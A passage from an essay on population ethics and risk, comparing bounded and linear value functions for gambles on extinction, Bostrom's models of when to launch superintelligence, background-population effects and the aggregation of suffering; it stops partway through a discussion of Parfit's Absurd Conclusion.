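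The model also leaves out the option of making AI safer first. In the 2025 follow-up, Jones estimates how much to spend on reducing the risk, again with γ = 2. Across 10 million simulations, with an initial extinction risk between 0% and 2%, the best level of spending averages about 8% of a year's GDP, even if only people alive today count. In about a third of the simulations, the best level is zero, because the risk is too small or spending does too little to reduce it.

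### Life-years for people now alive

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom put safety far ahead of speed for the sake of all the people who might ever live. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) considers only the interests of people now alive, for whom even a delay of a few decades could be fatal. It compares superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

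The simplest version offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left to live. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a risk x of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

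(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97%. The break-even probability of success is 40/1,400, or 2.9%. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

This calculation treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom thinks most people don't value extra years this way, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. To allow for this, he uses the utility function x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x is now the number of remaining life-years, adjusted for quality and discounted over time. His main value of γ, 0.26, comes from research in health economics. It makes utility proportional to x^0.74, which is concave but has no upper bound.

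The table applies this function and two bounded ones to the choice between 40 and 1,400 years, leaving out discounting and differences in quality.

| Value of x remaining years | Break-even probability | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2.9% | 97% |
| x^0.74 | 7.2% | 93% |
| x/(x + 40) | 51% | 49% |
| x/(x + 4) | 91% | 9% |

Bostrom's curve lowers the acceptable risk by only about four percentage points. A substantial reduction requires a ceiling on the value of a longer life. To produce a cutoff similar to Jones's for consumption, that ceiling must be so low that 40 years are already worth about nine-tenths as much as the longest possible life.

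Bostrom considers a view of this kind, the "full cup" stance that life beyond about 70 adds little because a person has already had a full life. It would justify much longer delays, although people could still gain from a better quality of life. Bostrom rejects it, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because they now bring illness, loneliness and loss of independence. A medical breakthrough that restored youth would remove those causes. Bostrom also cites Tsevat and colleagues, who in 1998 asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. That is evidence against a ceiling at 70 but doesn't show whether the thousandth year of a life would be as valuable as the eightieth.

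### When to launch

In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. Waiting lowers the risk at launch, but people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Suppose an immediate launch has a 50% risk of killing everyone and safety research cuts the remaining risk by 5% a year. Bostrom's formulas then give the results below, where each row adds an assumption to the one above.

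| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All life-years count equally | 9 years | 32% |
| Later years count for less, at 3% a year | 15 years | 23% |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6 years | 37% |
| Utility is concave, with γ = 0.26 | 9 years | 31% |

Concave utility adds about three years to the wait and lowers the risk people accept by six percentage points. It also makes an immediate launch the best choice in fewer cases. But people still accept a risk of almost one in three, because they have a 2.5% chance of dying anyway in each year they wait.

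In a more detailed model, safety research progresses fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then test the system itself. The best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. Bostrom warns that trying to enforce a pause could backfire, for example by moving development to less careful countries or by leading to a permanent ban.

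The best time to launch also differs between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live through a long delay, so they should usually prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the wait.

All these results depend on people's risk of death without superintelligence. If medical advances alone raised life expectancy to 1,400 years, the simplest model would justify no risk unless superintelligence also improved the quality of life. If superintelligence made life twice as good, the highest acceptable risk would be 50% if value is linear and about 40% if it follows x^0.74. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a long delay, particularly for people who do not discount the future much.

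### The objection to a 97% risk

The 97% figure drew criticism online. One critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also mean the expected share of the population that dies. The simplest model then gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people, as long as the survivors get 1,400 years each. The critic thought almost everyone would find the second deal horrible. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, since 3% of humanity could rebuild civilisation.

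Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching superintelligence increases life expectancy whenever the risk is below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The later models add considerations that the simplest one ignores, such as diminishing utility, but they still leave out much that matters to policy. Bostrom also suggested that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected outcomes were the same.

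The critic answered that the problem remains in the later models, where the best launch date can still carry a 32% risk. This is a fair objection to basing policy on any of the cutoffs. Bostrom's reply corrects a misreading of the 97% figure, but the more detailed models still give no weight to people who do not yet exist.

Other critics objected that people now alive want their children to flourish and humanity to continue, as well as a long life for themselves. Bostrom agreed that such preferences exist. He said that concern for existing people alone was one part of a more complex moral view, not a position to adopt all things considered.

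Even a modest concern for the future makes a large difference. The critic who pointed to the footnote also adapted Bostrom's model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the first row of the table above, this would reduce life expectancy from 774 years to about 697, extend the wait from 9 years to about 22, and cut the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

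### From existing people to a larger civilisation

Jones's low cutoffs for risks taken to raise consumption do not justify refusing MacAskill's gamble. Those cutoffs are low because there is a ceiling on how much wealth can benefit each person. A eutopia 20 times the size would mainly contain more people, and Jones's model adds up their utility without any ceiling. If they lived as long and consumed as much as people in common-sense eutopia, the larger society would be worth 20 times as much, and the model would then justify a 95% risk of extinction, the same as the linear view.

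Bostrom's model gives the opposite answer because it counts only people who already exist. If the inhabitants of common-sense eutopia already have lives as long and as good as any successor civilisation could give them, they would gain nothing from 19 more eutopias, so no risk of extinction would be worth taking. In the simplest version of the model, people today would accept a 97% risk of extinction because they expect to die within about 40 years. The model therefore supports keeping a secure eutopia once people have one, but gives people who are still ageing and dying little reason for caution.

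## What happens when the rest of the universe is counted

The break-even probabilities so far ignore any value outside the civilisation at stake. But if the value of the whole world has a ceiling, past lives on Earth and any lives in distant galaxies also count towards it. The lives that exist whatever we choose are called the background population. When that population is large, someone with a bounded value function may have no reason to refuse MacAskill's 10% gamble.

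### How a background straightens the curve

Suppose the rest of the universe contains b common-sense eutopias' worth of wellbeing. Human extinction then leaves the world with the value v(b) instead of 0. The secure future gives it v(b + S) and a successful gamble gives it v(b + L), so the break-even probability is

p* = (v(b + S) − v(b))/(v(b + L) − v(b)).

With v(n) = n/(n + 1), S = 1 and L = 20, p* is 52.5% if nothing else exists, as before. If 1,000 units already exist, the eutopia adds about one millionth of the ceiling to the world's value and the larger civilisation adds about 19.6 millionths. p* is then 5.1%, barely above the 5% of a linear view.

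| Background, in eutopias | p* for L = 20 | p* for L = 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 12.9% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 5.9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| 10^24 | 5% | about 1 in 10^22 |
| Linear view, any background | 5% | 1 in 10^22 |

With the function n/(n + k), a background of b has exactly the same effect on p* as raising k by b. Refusing the 10% gamble therefore requires k + b, rather than k alone, to be below 18. If k is 1, a background of 17 eutopias is enough to make the gamble acceptable. For a prize of 10^22 stars, however, a background of 1,000 still justifies refusing any chance below 0.1%, and the view becomes fully linear only when the background is much larger than the prize.

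Forethought's general reason is that a concave curve is nearly straight over a small stretch, and whatever humanity does is a small part of what the universe contains. But how small the stretch must be depends on how sharply the curve bends, and on some bounded functions one eutopia is too large a stretch, however many already exist. On the hyperbolic tangent, scaled so that one eutopia alone is halfway to the ceiling, each further eutopia closes about two-thirds of the remaining gap. With 1,000 eutopias in the background, p* is 67%, higher than the 50% it would be in an empty universe.

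Keeping the caution in this way has a drawback. With 1,000 eutopias in the background, the gap left below the ceiling is less than one part in 10^476 of the ceiling's height, so any good that the ceiling does not cover, however slight, would settle the choice. A function could also rise linearly to the total that the universe already contains and level off just above it, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the morally correct function bent at that point.

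### The convergence theorem

Tarsney and Thomas prove a related result for average utilitarianism and variable value views. For any two populations that could be added to a background population with average welfare c, these theories rank the additions as critical-level utilitarianism does with critical level c, provided the background is large enough. Adding n people, each with welfare w, then counts for n × (w − c).

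The reason is easiest to see for average utilitarianism. Adding n people with welfare w to a background of Z people changes the average by

n × (w − c)/(Z + n).

When Z is far larger than n, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the ranking depends only on n × (w − c). On a variable value view, a large background population also brings the function of population size close to its ceiling, so extra people affect value almost entirely by changing the average.

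The two theories also converge on how large one difference in value is compared with another, and therefore on how to rank gambles. Tarsney and Thomas credit Carl Shulman with sketching a very similar argument, without the theorems, in a 2014 blog post.

How large the background must be depends on the options being compared. For average utilitarianism, a formula gives a sufficient size. On its own, a eutopia at welfare 10 has a higher average than a population 20 times as large at welfare 9. But if the background has an average welfare of 0, adding the larger population produces the higher overall average once the background exceeds about 12% of the eutopia's population. No such formula covers all variable value views, because their function of population size can stay almost linear up to any chosen size before it levels off. For any actual background, some variable value view therefore still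 ranks populations much as total utilitarianism does. The theorem also covers only worlds with finitely many lives.

Using the background average as the critical level has odd consequences. Suppose that average is 8. A successor civilisation 20 times the size of the eutopia, whose members have good lives at 6, would count for 20 × (6 − 8) = −40, so extinction would be better than creating it. Common-sense eutopia, at 10, would also make the world worse if most lives in the universe belonged to aliens with an average welfare of 12. If the background average is just below 10, the eutopia adds little value, so gambling it for higher welfare risks little. Against a successor with the same population and a welfare of 100, p* is 10% if the background average is 0 but only 1.1% if it is 9.

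A low background average causes the opposite problem. In an empty universe, the function N/(N + 1) ranks the eutopia above the successor described earlier, which has 20,000 times the population and a welfare of 0.01. With a background average of 0, the same function ranks the successor higher once the background population is more than about 1,050 times the eutopia's. Tarsney and Thomas call this result Repugnant Addition and find it nearly as hard to accept as the Repugnant Conclusion.

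They identify one theory that does not become additive, geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism. It orders everyone from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. Suppose everyone in the eutopia and in a successor 20 times its size has the same welfare, above that of anyone in the background. If the weight halves over one eutopia's population, p* is 50% however large the background is. But the theory has bizarre implications in other cases. If the background contains enough people with welfare 100, it is better to add two people at 99 than one at 98 and one at 1,000. Adding one excellent life, just below the best in the background, can also make the world so much worse that no number of still better lives would make up for it.

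A large background makes survival more important on these theories, too. Tarsney and Thomas consider a present generation of 10^10 people at welfare 1 and a possible future of 10^17 people at welfare 2, with a 50% chance of extinction. For an average utilitarian with no background, cutting that chance by one in 100 million is worth as much as raising each present person's welfare by about 0.00000002 units. With a background of 10^20 lives at welfare 0, it is worth as much as raising it by 0.2 units, a fifth of the present generation's welfare. With such a background, the view therefore gives great weight to avoiding extinction, but it gives proportionally more to a civilisation 20 times the size.

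### How large the background is

The estimates for life on Earth start from deliberately low figures. At least 10^11 wild mammals are alive today. If the number was no smaller in the past and a tenth of them died each year, about 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago. The same calculation gives 5 × 10^20 vertebrates, most of them fish, assuming 10^13 were alive at a time over 500 million years. Only about 10^11 humans have ever lived.

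The accessible universe, the part we could in principle travel to, contains about 20 billion galaxies, and the observable universe contains about 400 billion. Space shows no measurable curvature, which implies that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times larger than the observable part, and so at least 154 times larger than the accessible part. If life arises independently in many places, more than 99% of it is therefore out of our reach.

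Tarsney and Thomas are confident that the background is many times larger than the present human population. They are much less confident that it is larger than any population humanity might grow into, since that would require civilisations elsewhere, whose existence they call "entirely speculative". The welfare of the background is even more uncertain. Most small animals die young, so their average welfare may be close to zero or slightly negative. The average welfare of advanced aliens could be anywhere from very high to very low.

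MacAskill's gamble is a harder test than a choice that affects only present people, because even the secure future is vast. In Forethought's version of common-sense utopia, 100 billion people are alive at any time. If each lives for a century, about 5 × 10^18 people will live over five billion years. The table compares possible background populations with that number. It uses the variable value function N/(N + 1) and assumes that the successor has the same quality of life.

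| Background | Number of lives | In eutopia populations | p* for L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past mammals | 6.6 × 10^17 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Past vertebrates, each counted as 1/50 | 10^19 | 2 | 29% |
| Past vertebrates, counted in full | 5 × 10^20 | 100 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 alien civilisations of the eutopia's size | 5 × 10^21 | 1,000 | 5.1% |

On this function, whether to accept the 10% gamble depends on whether fish count. The philosopher Shelly Kagan proposes that simpler animals should count for less, with a mouse worth perhaps a fiftieth of a person. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this conflicts with the ideal of equal consideration for every being. They add that past mammals would still be equivalent to 10^13 people, a thousand times the present population, even if weighted by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons. That reply works for choices about the next few decades, but 10^13 is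 a tiny fraction of the eutopia's population, so someone who accepts such weights can ignore past mammals when considering MacAskill's gamble. The weights do not justify ignoring alien civilisations, whose members might be at least as complex as we are.

Past life on Earth is less of a problem for bounded total utilitarianism, because value on that view depends on total wellbeing, not the number of lives. For past vertebrates to add up to 17 eutopias, their average lifetime wellbeing would have to be 17% of that of a person who lives for a century in utopia, which is implausible for animals such as fish. The objection to this view therefore depends almost entirely on there being happy aliens.

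It also requires near certainty that they exist. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the background contains 1,000 eutopias and a 1% chance that it contains nothing. On the function n/(n + 1), p* is then 52.4%, almost the same as if humanity were certainly alone. The 1% chance largely determines this result because a eutopia would add half of the ceiling to an empty universe but only a millionth to one that already contains 1,000. The secure future is better than the 10% gamble unless the chance of an empty universe is below about 1 in 420,000. Tarsney and Thomas derive agreement about gambles only where a large enough background is certain. Uncertainty about the background therefore preserves the case for caution, but uncomfortably, since the choice then depends on a hypothesis that the person making it may think very unlikely.

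An infinite universe would be a bigger problem for the bounded view than a large finite one. If the universe contains infinitely many happy lives, the value of total wellbeing is at its ceiling whether or not humanity survives, so the view gives no reason to prefer either outcome. For average and variable value views, Tarsney and Thomas suggest applying the critical-level formula to the finite part of the universe that our choices can change, although an infinite background may have no well-defined average.

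### Ancient Egypt and remote galaxies

Many philosophers find it absurd that the rest of the universe should matter here. Jeff McMahan in 1981 and Derek Parfit in 1984 raised this objection to average utilitarianism. On that theory, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, so research in Egyptology would be relevant to the decision.

Beckstead and Thomas extend the complaint to every theory that is timid, meaning that it allows someone to refuse an arbitrarily large gain in order to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Their argument compares three prospects, with probabilities p and q and numbers of good lives n and N:

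| Prospect | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n | 0 | 0 |
| B | n | n | 0 |
| C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

On a timid theory, there are cases where C is no better than B although N is a trillion times n and q is less than a trillionth of p. Now suppose that the n lives in the first column are in another galaxy, where nobody here can affect them. Doing nothing then gives prospect A. Choosing B creates n lives with the tiny probability q, while choosing C creates a trillion times as many with a probability more than a trillion times greater. C seems obviously better, but on the timid theory it is not.

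The function n/(n + 1) gives an example with less extreme numbers. Let p be 50%, q be 0.05% and n be 1,000 eutopias. B is worth 0.5005 × 1,000/1,001 = 0.5. C is worth less than 0.5 however large N is, because every outcome is worth less than 1. A 0.05% chance of creating 1,000 eutopias is therefore better than a 50% chance of creating a billion.

A defender can point out that C succeeds only when the other galaxy is already full of happy people, while B succeeds only when it is empty, so someone who wants there to be at least one flourishing civilisation has a reason to prefer B. But that reason looks weak when C offers odds a thousand times better and a prize a million times larger. Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest dependence on distant lives might be acceptable, but they object to dependence this extreme and think it would be strange even if the unaffected lives were nearby.

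*Egyptology and Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2023) turns the complaint into an argument for taking long shots. The argument uses the principle that a prospect is always better than any other that it stochastically dominates. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level. For example, a coin toss for 10 or 30 dominates a coin toss for 10 or 20, whichever side brings the larger prize in each toss.

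The argument also needs a separability principle, under which adding the same background to two prospects never changes which is better. Russell showed that the unrestricted version conflicts with stochastic dominance. Suppose one prospect pays out a St. Petersburg game if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, while another does the reverse. They are equally good. Now add a copy of the heads prospect to each. The first combination pays double on heads and nothing on tails, while the second pays out one game either way. The second stochastically dominates the first, so adding the same thing to two equally good prospects has made one better than the other.

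Wilkinson responds by restricting separability to backgrounds that are statistically independent of the choice, as events in ancient Egypt usually are. Suppose our uncertainty about the total value of the rest of the universe follows a Laplace distribution, which peaks in the middle and falls off exponentially on both sides, with a scale of 20 eutopias. The 10% gamble combined with this background stochastically dominates the secure eutopia combined with the same background. The gamble is therefore better under any value function, bounded or not, that always rises with the universe's total value. Even the restricted separability then implies that the gamble is better without the background too.

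Unlike the earlier example of a universe that might be empty, this distribution includes universes whose total value is far below zero, and the result depends on them. Wilkinson notes that the reasoning also establishes almost every verdict of linear expected value theory, including recklessness about tiny chances, which even opponents of a bounded view may not want. Those who find recklessness harder to believe than that our choices should depend on facts about ancient Egypt can reject separability instead.

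### Counting only what we can affect

One way to keep distant lives out of the calculation is to apply the ceiling only to the part of the universe that our choices could influence. This returns p* for MacAskill's gamble to 52.5%, and calculating it no longer requires knowing anything about ancient Egypt or aliens beyond our reach.

Tarsney and Thomas object that the restriction gives up the appealing idea that we have reason to make the world as a whole better. They also show that the restriction can set people with identical values against each other. In their example, two average utilitarians count only the future. Agent A first chooses between creating one person at welfare 0, who will die before Agent B acts, and one at −1, who will live afterwards. Agent B then chooses between creating three people at 5 and one at 6.

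If A creates the person at 0, B ignores that person and creates the one at 6, so the average is 6 in B's future and 3 from A's earlier standpoint. If A instead creates the person at −1, B has to count them. B then creates the three people at 5, because this gives an average of 3.5, while creating the one at 6 would give 2.5. A prefers 3.5 to 3 and therefore creates the miserable person. Yet both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 to this outcome, since the average would then be 3.75 for A and 5 for B.

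The same conflict can divide generations who agree about all the facts and share a bounded value function. Suppose that the inhabitants of common-sense eutopia are halfway through it and can gamble the remaining half on a 30% chance of a further 20 eutopias' worth of wellbeing. If they use the value function n/(n + 1) and count only the future, they need a chance of at least 35%, so they refuse. The founders, who counted the whole history from the beginning, would have wanted them to accept any chance above 27%. The founders would therefore have a reason to bind their descendants in advance.

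The restriction might not remove every large background either. Our choices will probably have little effect on how many wild animals live at each level of welfare over the next century, so at least 10^14 vertebrates remain in the background of most decisions. But that number is far too small to matter in a choice about 5 × 10^18 people, so the serious problem for MacAskill's gamble is the conflict between agents.

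### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

Forethought considers views that apply the ceiling to what humanity adds to the universe. On such a difference-making view, p* for the gamble remains 52.5% however large the rest of the universe is. Forethought thinks a bounded view would have to work this way to match common intuitions about the secure future.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, show that combining this way of thinking with aversion to risk leads to violations of stochastic dominance. The problem arises equally when the caution comes from a ceiling. In a version of their example, a coin toss settles whether the rest of the universe contains 10 eutopias or none, and humanity has two options:

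| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the universe | 10 | 0 |
| Humanity's contribution with option A | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity's contribution with option B | 0 | 1,020 |
| Total with option A | 20 | 10 |
| Total with option B | 10 | 1,020 |

Option A gives the universe an even chance of containing 10 or 20 eutopias, and option B gives it an even chance of 10 or 1,020. B stochastically dominates A, so anyone who cares only about how good the universe is should choose B. But suppose we apply the function n/(n + 1) only to the eutopias humanity contributes, which number 10 under A and either 0 or 1,020, with equal probability, under B. Then A is worth 10/11, or about 0.91, and B is worth half of 1,020/1,021, or just under 0.5. A remains better however many eutopias humanity might contribute under B.

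Difference-making can also lead several agents to a worse outcome overall. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. If both chose the risky project, exactly one would succeed. Each wants to avoid the risk of personally saving no one, so both choose the safe project. Together they save four lives and do some harm, whereas the two risky projects would certainly have saved four lives and done no harm.

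The outcomes need not be linked in this way if enough agents are involved. Suppose a million distant civilisations each face MacAskill's gamble, with independent chances of success. If all of them refuse, the universe contains a million eutopias. If all of them accept, about 100,000 succeed, and there is almost certainly close to two million eutopias' worth of wellbeing. If each civilisation puts a low ceiling on the value of its own contribution, they all refuse and together lose about half the wellbeing they could have had.

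Greaves and colleagues argue that such preferences cannot express pure benevolence, because each agent cares about being the one who makes the difference. They do not conclude that the preferences are always wrong, since people may have other legitimate concerns, such as wanting their lives to be meaningful. Someone who thinks that humans have special reason to care about humanity could accept the ceiling on that basis. The argument for the secure future would then rest on loyalty to our own civilisation, not on an impartial ranking of outcomes.

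An online post, *Better difference-making views*, proposes several repairs, one of which is to sort each option's possible outcomes from worst to best before measuring the difference, so that it no longer matters which outcomes occur on heads and which on tails. In the example above, doing nothing leads to 0 or 10, option A to 10 or 20 and option B to 10 or 1,020. Compared with doing nothing, A adds 10 to both the worst and the best outcome, while B adds 10 to the worst and 1,010 to the best, so B is now better, as stochastic dominance requires. However, most of the views in the post allow the ranking of two options to depend on whether a third is available, and they may support some risky bets even more strongly than risk neutrality does.

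## How suffering is counted when value is bounded

A ceiling on the value humanity adds to the universe brings the break-even probability for a eutopia 20 times the size back to 52.5%, but that figure assumes that neither civilisation contains anything bad, and real ones would probably contain some suffering. A limit on the value of good things does not settle how much bad things count or whether good things can make up for them. Depending on the answers, the case for the secure future can become stronger, weaker or very hard to believe.

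### Separate and joint aggregation

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought describes two ways to combine goods and bads. Let g be the amount of good in a future and b the amount of bad, measured so that one unit of each cancels out on a linear view. Separate aggregation applies the value function to goods and bads individually and adds the results:

v(g) + v(−b).

Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the function:

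v(g − b).

Suppose that x units of good have value v(x) = x/(1 + x) and x units of bad have value v(−x) = −x/(1 + x). Forethought's example compares a mixed outcome, with 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad, to a pure outcome with 5 units of good and no bad. The pure outcome is worth 5/6 = 0.83 under either method of aggregation. Under separate aggregation, the mixed outcome is worth 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41, so it is worse than the pure one. Under joint aggregation, which values the net 9 units of good, the mixed outcome is worth 9/10 = 0.9, so it is better.

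The gap becomes enormous for large civilisations. The table gives the value of futures that put 99% of their resources into goods and 1% into bads, with size measured in common-sense eutopias.

| Size | Separate aggregation | Joint aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the solar system) | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.999 |
| 10^22 (all affectable stars) | about 0 | almost 1 |

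Joint aggregation barely changes the earlier results. For a eutopia 20 times the size of the solar-system future, p*, the minimum chance of success that justifies the gamble, is 52%. Separate aggregation raises it to 62%, because goods are plentiful and soon get close to their ceiling, while bads are rare and continue to count almost in full. Total value therefore peaks at about 10 times the size of the solar-system future, and beyond about 101 times, the solar-system future is better than even a guaranteed larger civilisation.

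Separate aggregation therefore makes scale itself a disadvantage, whether or not reaching that scale is risky. This favours the secure future, but for a strange reason. Suppose someone offered the people of the solar system 1,000 more societies exactly like their own, around distant stars, and they had to give nothing up in return. Each would be good if it were the only one, yet accepting would cut the value of the future from 0.49 to 0.09. With the mirrored function, separate aggregation also gives nearly the same value to very good and very bad civilisations if they are large enough. A civilisation that fills 10^22 stars has a value just above 0 if it is 99% good and just below 0 if it is 99% bad.

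A vast successor civilisation could avoid the penalty only if it were almost perfectly free of bads. Forethought calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and supposes that common-sense utopia is at least halfway to the upper limit on value. If a civilisation spans 10^22 stars and one part in 10^22 of it is bad, the bads are equivalent to one star system. They are then at least halfway to the limit on badness and cancel at least half the value of the goods, so the future is not mostly great. One part in 10^22 of today's global wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

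Raising the ceiling increases the tolerable share of bads only slowly. With the function n/(n + 900), that share is about one part in 10^19. But this ceiling is already high enough to make MacAskill's 10% gamble on a eutopia 20 times the size worth taking, at least if both civilisations are free of bads.

### A limit on badness

Under the mirrored function, no future can be worse than −1 either. Forethought considers any meaningful lower bound implausible under either method.

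Under separate aggregation, a world with 1,000 units of bad and nothing good has a value of −0.999. Adding a billion more units of bad lowers that value by less than 0.001, while adding a hundredth of a unit of good raises it by almost 0.01, so the view recommends adding both. Joint aggregation avoids this result because the extra bad would outweigh the extra good, but it makes terrible gambles attractive. In the same world, a gamble might have a 1% chance of adding enough good to cancel the existing suffering and a 99% chance of multiplying the suffering a billionfold. Under joint aggregation, the gamble's expected value is about −0.99, which is better than the −0.999 of leaving the world alone.

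These choices start from worlds that are already dreadful, but a lower bound also matters when the starting point is good. The next table gives p* for a successor 20 times the size of a secure eutopia when failure leads to a dystopia instead of extinction. A dystopia of size 20 contains as much bad as 20 eutopias contain good. In the last column, the value of goods still follows x/(1 + x), but each unit of bad subtracts 1, so value has no lower bound.

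| Result of failure | Linear view | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Dystopia of size 20 | 52.5% | 76% | 98% |
| Dystopia of size 1,000 | 98% | 77% | 99.95% |

If both positive and negative value are bounded, a 77% chance of success would justify the gamble even if failure filled all 10^22 stars with suffering. People adopt the bounded view to avoid reckless gambles, but under the linear view the gamble would need a much higher chance of success when failure means a dystopia of this kind, the worst possible outcome.

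Forethought's *The Saturation View*, which proposes that repeated experiences of a similar kind add less and less value, shows that every view that ranks prospects by expected value and sets a lower bound on value has a "cheap suffering" problem. Suppose someone thinks the rest of the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain an enormous amount of suffering already. They can do nothing, or take an action that creates one barely happy life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is not. If the existing suffering is great enough, the trillion extra lives count for almost nothing and these views recommend the action.

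A lower bound could at least be much further from zero than the upper one. Putting it closer to zero is untenable, because a civilisation made up mostly of suffering could then count as good. If the limit on goodness is 1 and the limit on badness is −0.5, then under separate aggregation a civilisation that is 99% bad approaches both limits as it grows, so its total value approaches 0.5, the same as that of common-sense eutopia.

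### No limit on badness and the pull towards extinction

If value has no lower bound, additional suffering never becomes negligible, but a small risk of a terrible future can outweigh everything else. Forethought gives the example of a view on which the best feasible future is worth 1, common-sense utopia 0.8, extinction 0 and the worst feasible future −10,000. On those figures, a successor project with more than about a 0.01% chance of leading to the worst feasible future is worse than extinction, even if it would otherwise lead to the best one.

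The same reasoning applies to the human future. If a civilisation heading for common-sense utopia has more than about a 0.008% chance of ending up as the worst feasible future, its expected value is negative and extinction would be better. The argument against gambling on a successor then also counts against human survival. Forethought finds it strange that the bounded views on which a modest future most easily counts as near-ideal are also unusually likely to favour extinction. It adds that human survival could still be the safer outcome if aliens would otherwise settle our part of the cosmos and would be more likely than humans to make it terrible.

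Staying small gives the secure future some protection. The figure of −10,000 is for the worst case with all the resources humanity might reach, and a society around one star could not produce nearly so much suffering. Suppose common-sense eutopia is worth 0.5 and the worst that could happen within the solar system is a dystopia of size 1, with a value of −1. The human future is then better than extinction as long as the chance of that dystopia is below a third. If suffering can be 100 times as intense as the eutopia's happiness, the limit falls to about 0.5%, which is still far higher than it would be for a civilisation that could use all the resources within reach. These limits apply only if the human future is certain to stay small, because a cruel regime that later left the solar system would make the large negative values possible again.

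Unlimited badness also leads to extreme judgements about tiny probabilities. *The Saturation View* describes a choice between two options. The first is a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering. The second is a billion billion galaxies of bliss, with a minute risk that a very large number of lives slightly worse than nothing will also exist. If badness has no limit, the first option is better however small the risk is, provided the number of such lives could be large enough. A ceiling on value was supposed to avoid this kind of verdict.

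A very deep lower bound is a compromise. Deepening the bound means that added suffering keeps most of its weight up to a larger scale, but also that a smaller risk of the worst outcome is enough to make extinction the better option. Suppose the limit is −B and the function for bads is −Bx/(x + B), so that the first unit of bad subtracts about 1. When the bads amount to B eutopias' worth, one more unit has a quarter of its original weight. If B is a million, added suffering loses that much weight only on a scale far beyond anything in one solar system. But a risk of about 1 in 2 million of the worst outcome is then enough to make extinction better than trying for a eutopia worth 0.5.

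Under separate aggregation, a lower bound further from zero than the upper bound also means that some amount of suffering is too great for any amount of happiness to outweigh. *The Saturation View* leaves open whether that is a fault. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, sets out an argument from intuitively plausible principles for a related conclusion, that no amount of wellbeing can compensate for suffering beyond a certain severity. This conclusion concerns how severe suffering is, while the one about the lower bound concerns its total amount.

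### Scale-tipping

Joint aggregation keeps the break-even probabilities close to their earlier values and does not lower a civilisation's value for being large. Its distinctive fault is what Forethought calls "scale tipping". If a future contains a million galaxies full of suffering and enough galaxies of flourishing to balance them exactly, it is worth 0 on a joint view, the same as extinction. Adding a single common-sense utopia around one star raises the net amount of good from 0 to 1 and the value of the whole future to 0.5, which makes it mostly great. If the added star system held an equal amount of suffering instead, the value would fall to −0.5.

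It is hard to believe that one star system could make so much difference among millions of galaxies. On a linear view, adding a eutopia also raises the total by 1, but 1 is tiny compared with the value of the best future. The problem arises from combining joint aggregation with a low ceiling, which makes the first unit of net good worth half of all the value that could ever be achieved.

The low ceiling also makes suffering nearly irrelevant in a successful civilisation. If the net good is 1,000 eutopias, adding one eutopia's worth of misery lowers the value by about 0.000001, whereas adding it to a single eutopia lowers the value by 0.5. A successor that filled 10^22 stars, 51% of them with flourishing and 49% with torment, would be almost at the ceiling, and replacing all the torment with flourishing would improve it by less than one part in 10^20. The linear view also ranks this successor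 above common-sense eutopia, but on that view replacing the torment would make the future 50 times as good.

Variable value views, which multiply average wellbeing by a function of population size, avoid scale-tipping. When happy and miserable lives balance across millions of galaxies, average wellbeing is zero, and one more eutopia hardly changes it. If 1% of the population is miserable, the average falls slightly, by the same proportion whatever the civilisation's size. But these views also limit how much the number of victims can matter. In a world where everyone suffers equally, multiplying the population by a million has little effect once the function of population size is near its upper limit. Removing that limit for bad worlds alone would make the view again tend to favour extinction.

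### Parfit's Absurd Conclusion

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered a limit on the value of extra happy lives as a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but rejected the limit because of what it implies about suffering.

1. The quality of life always matters. It is bad if everyone who lives is worse off than everyone who might have lived instead.
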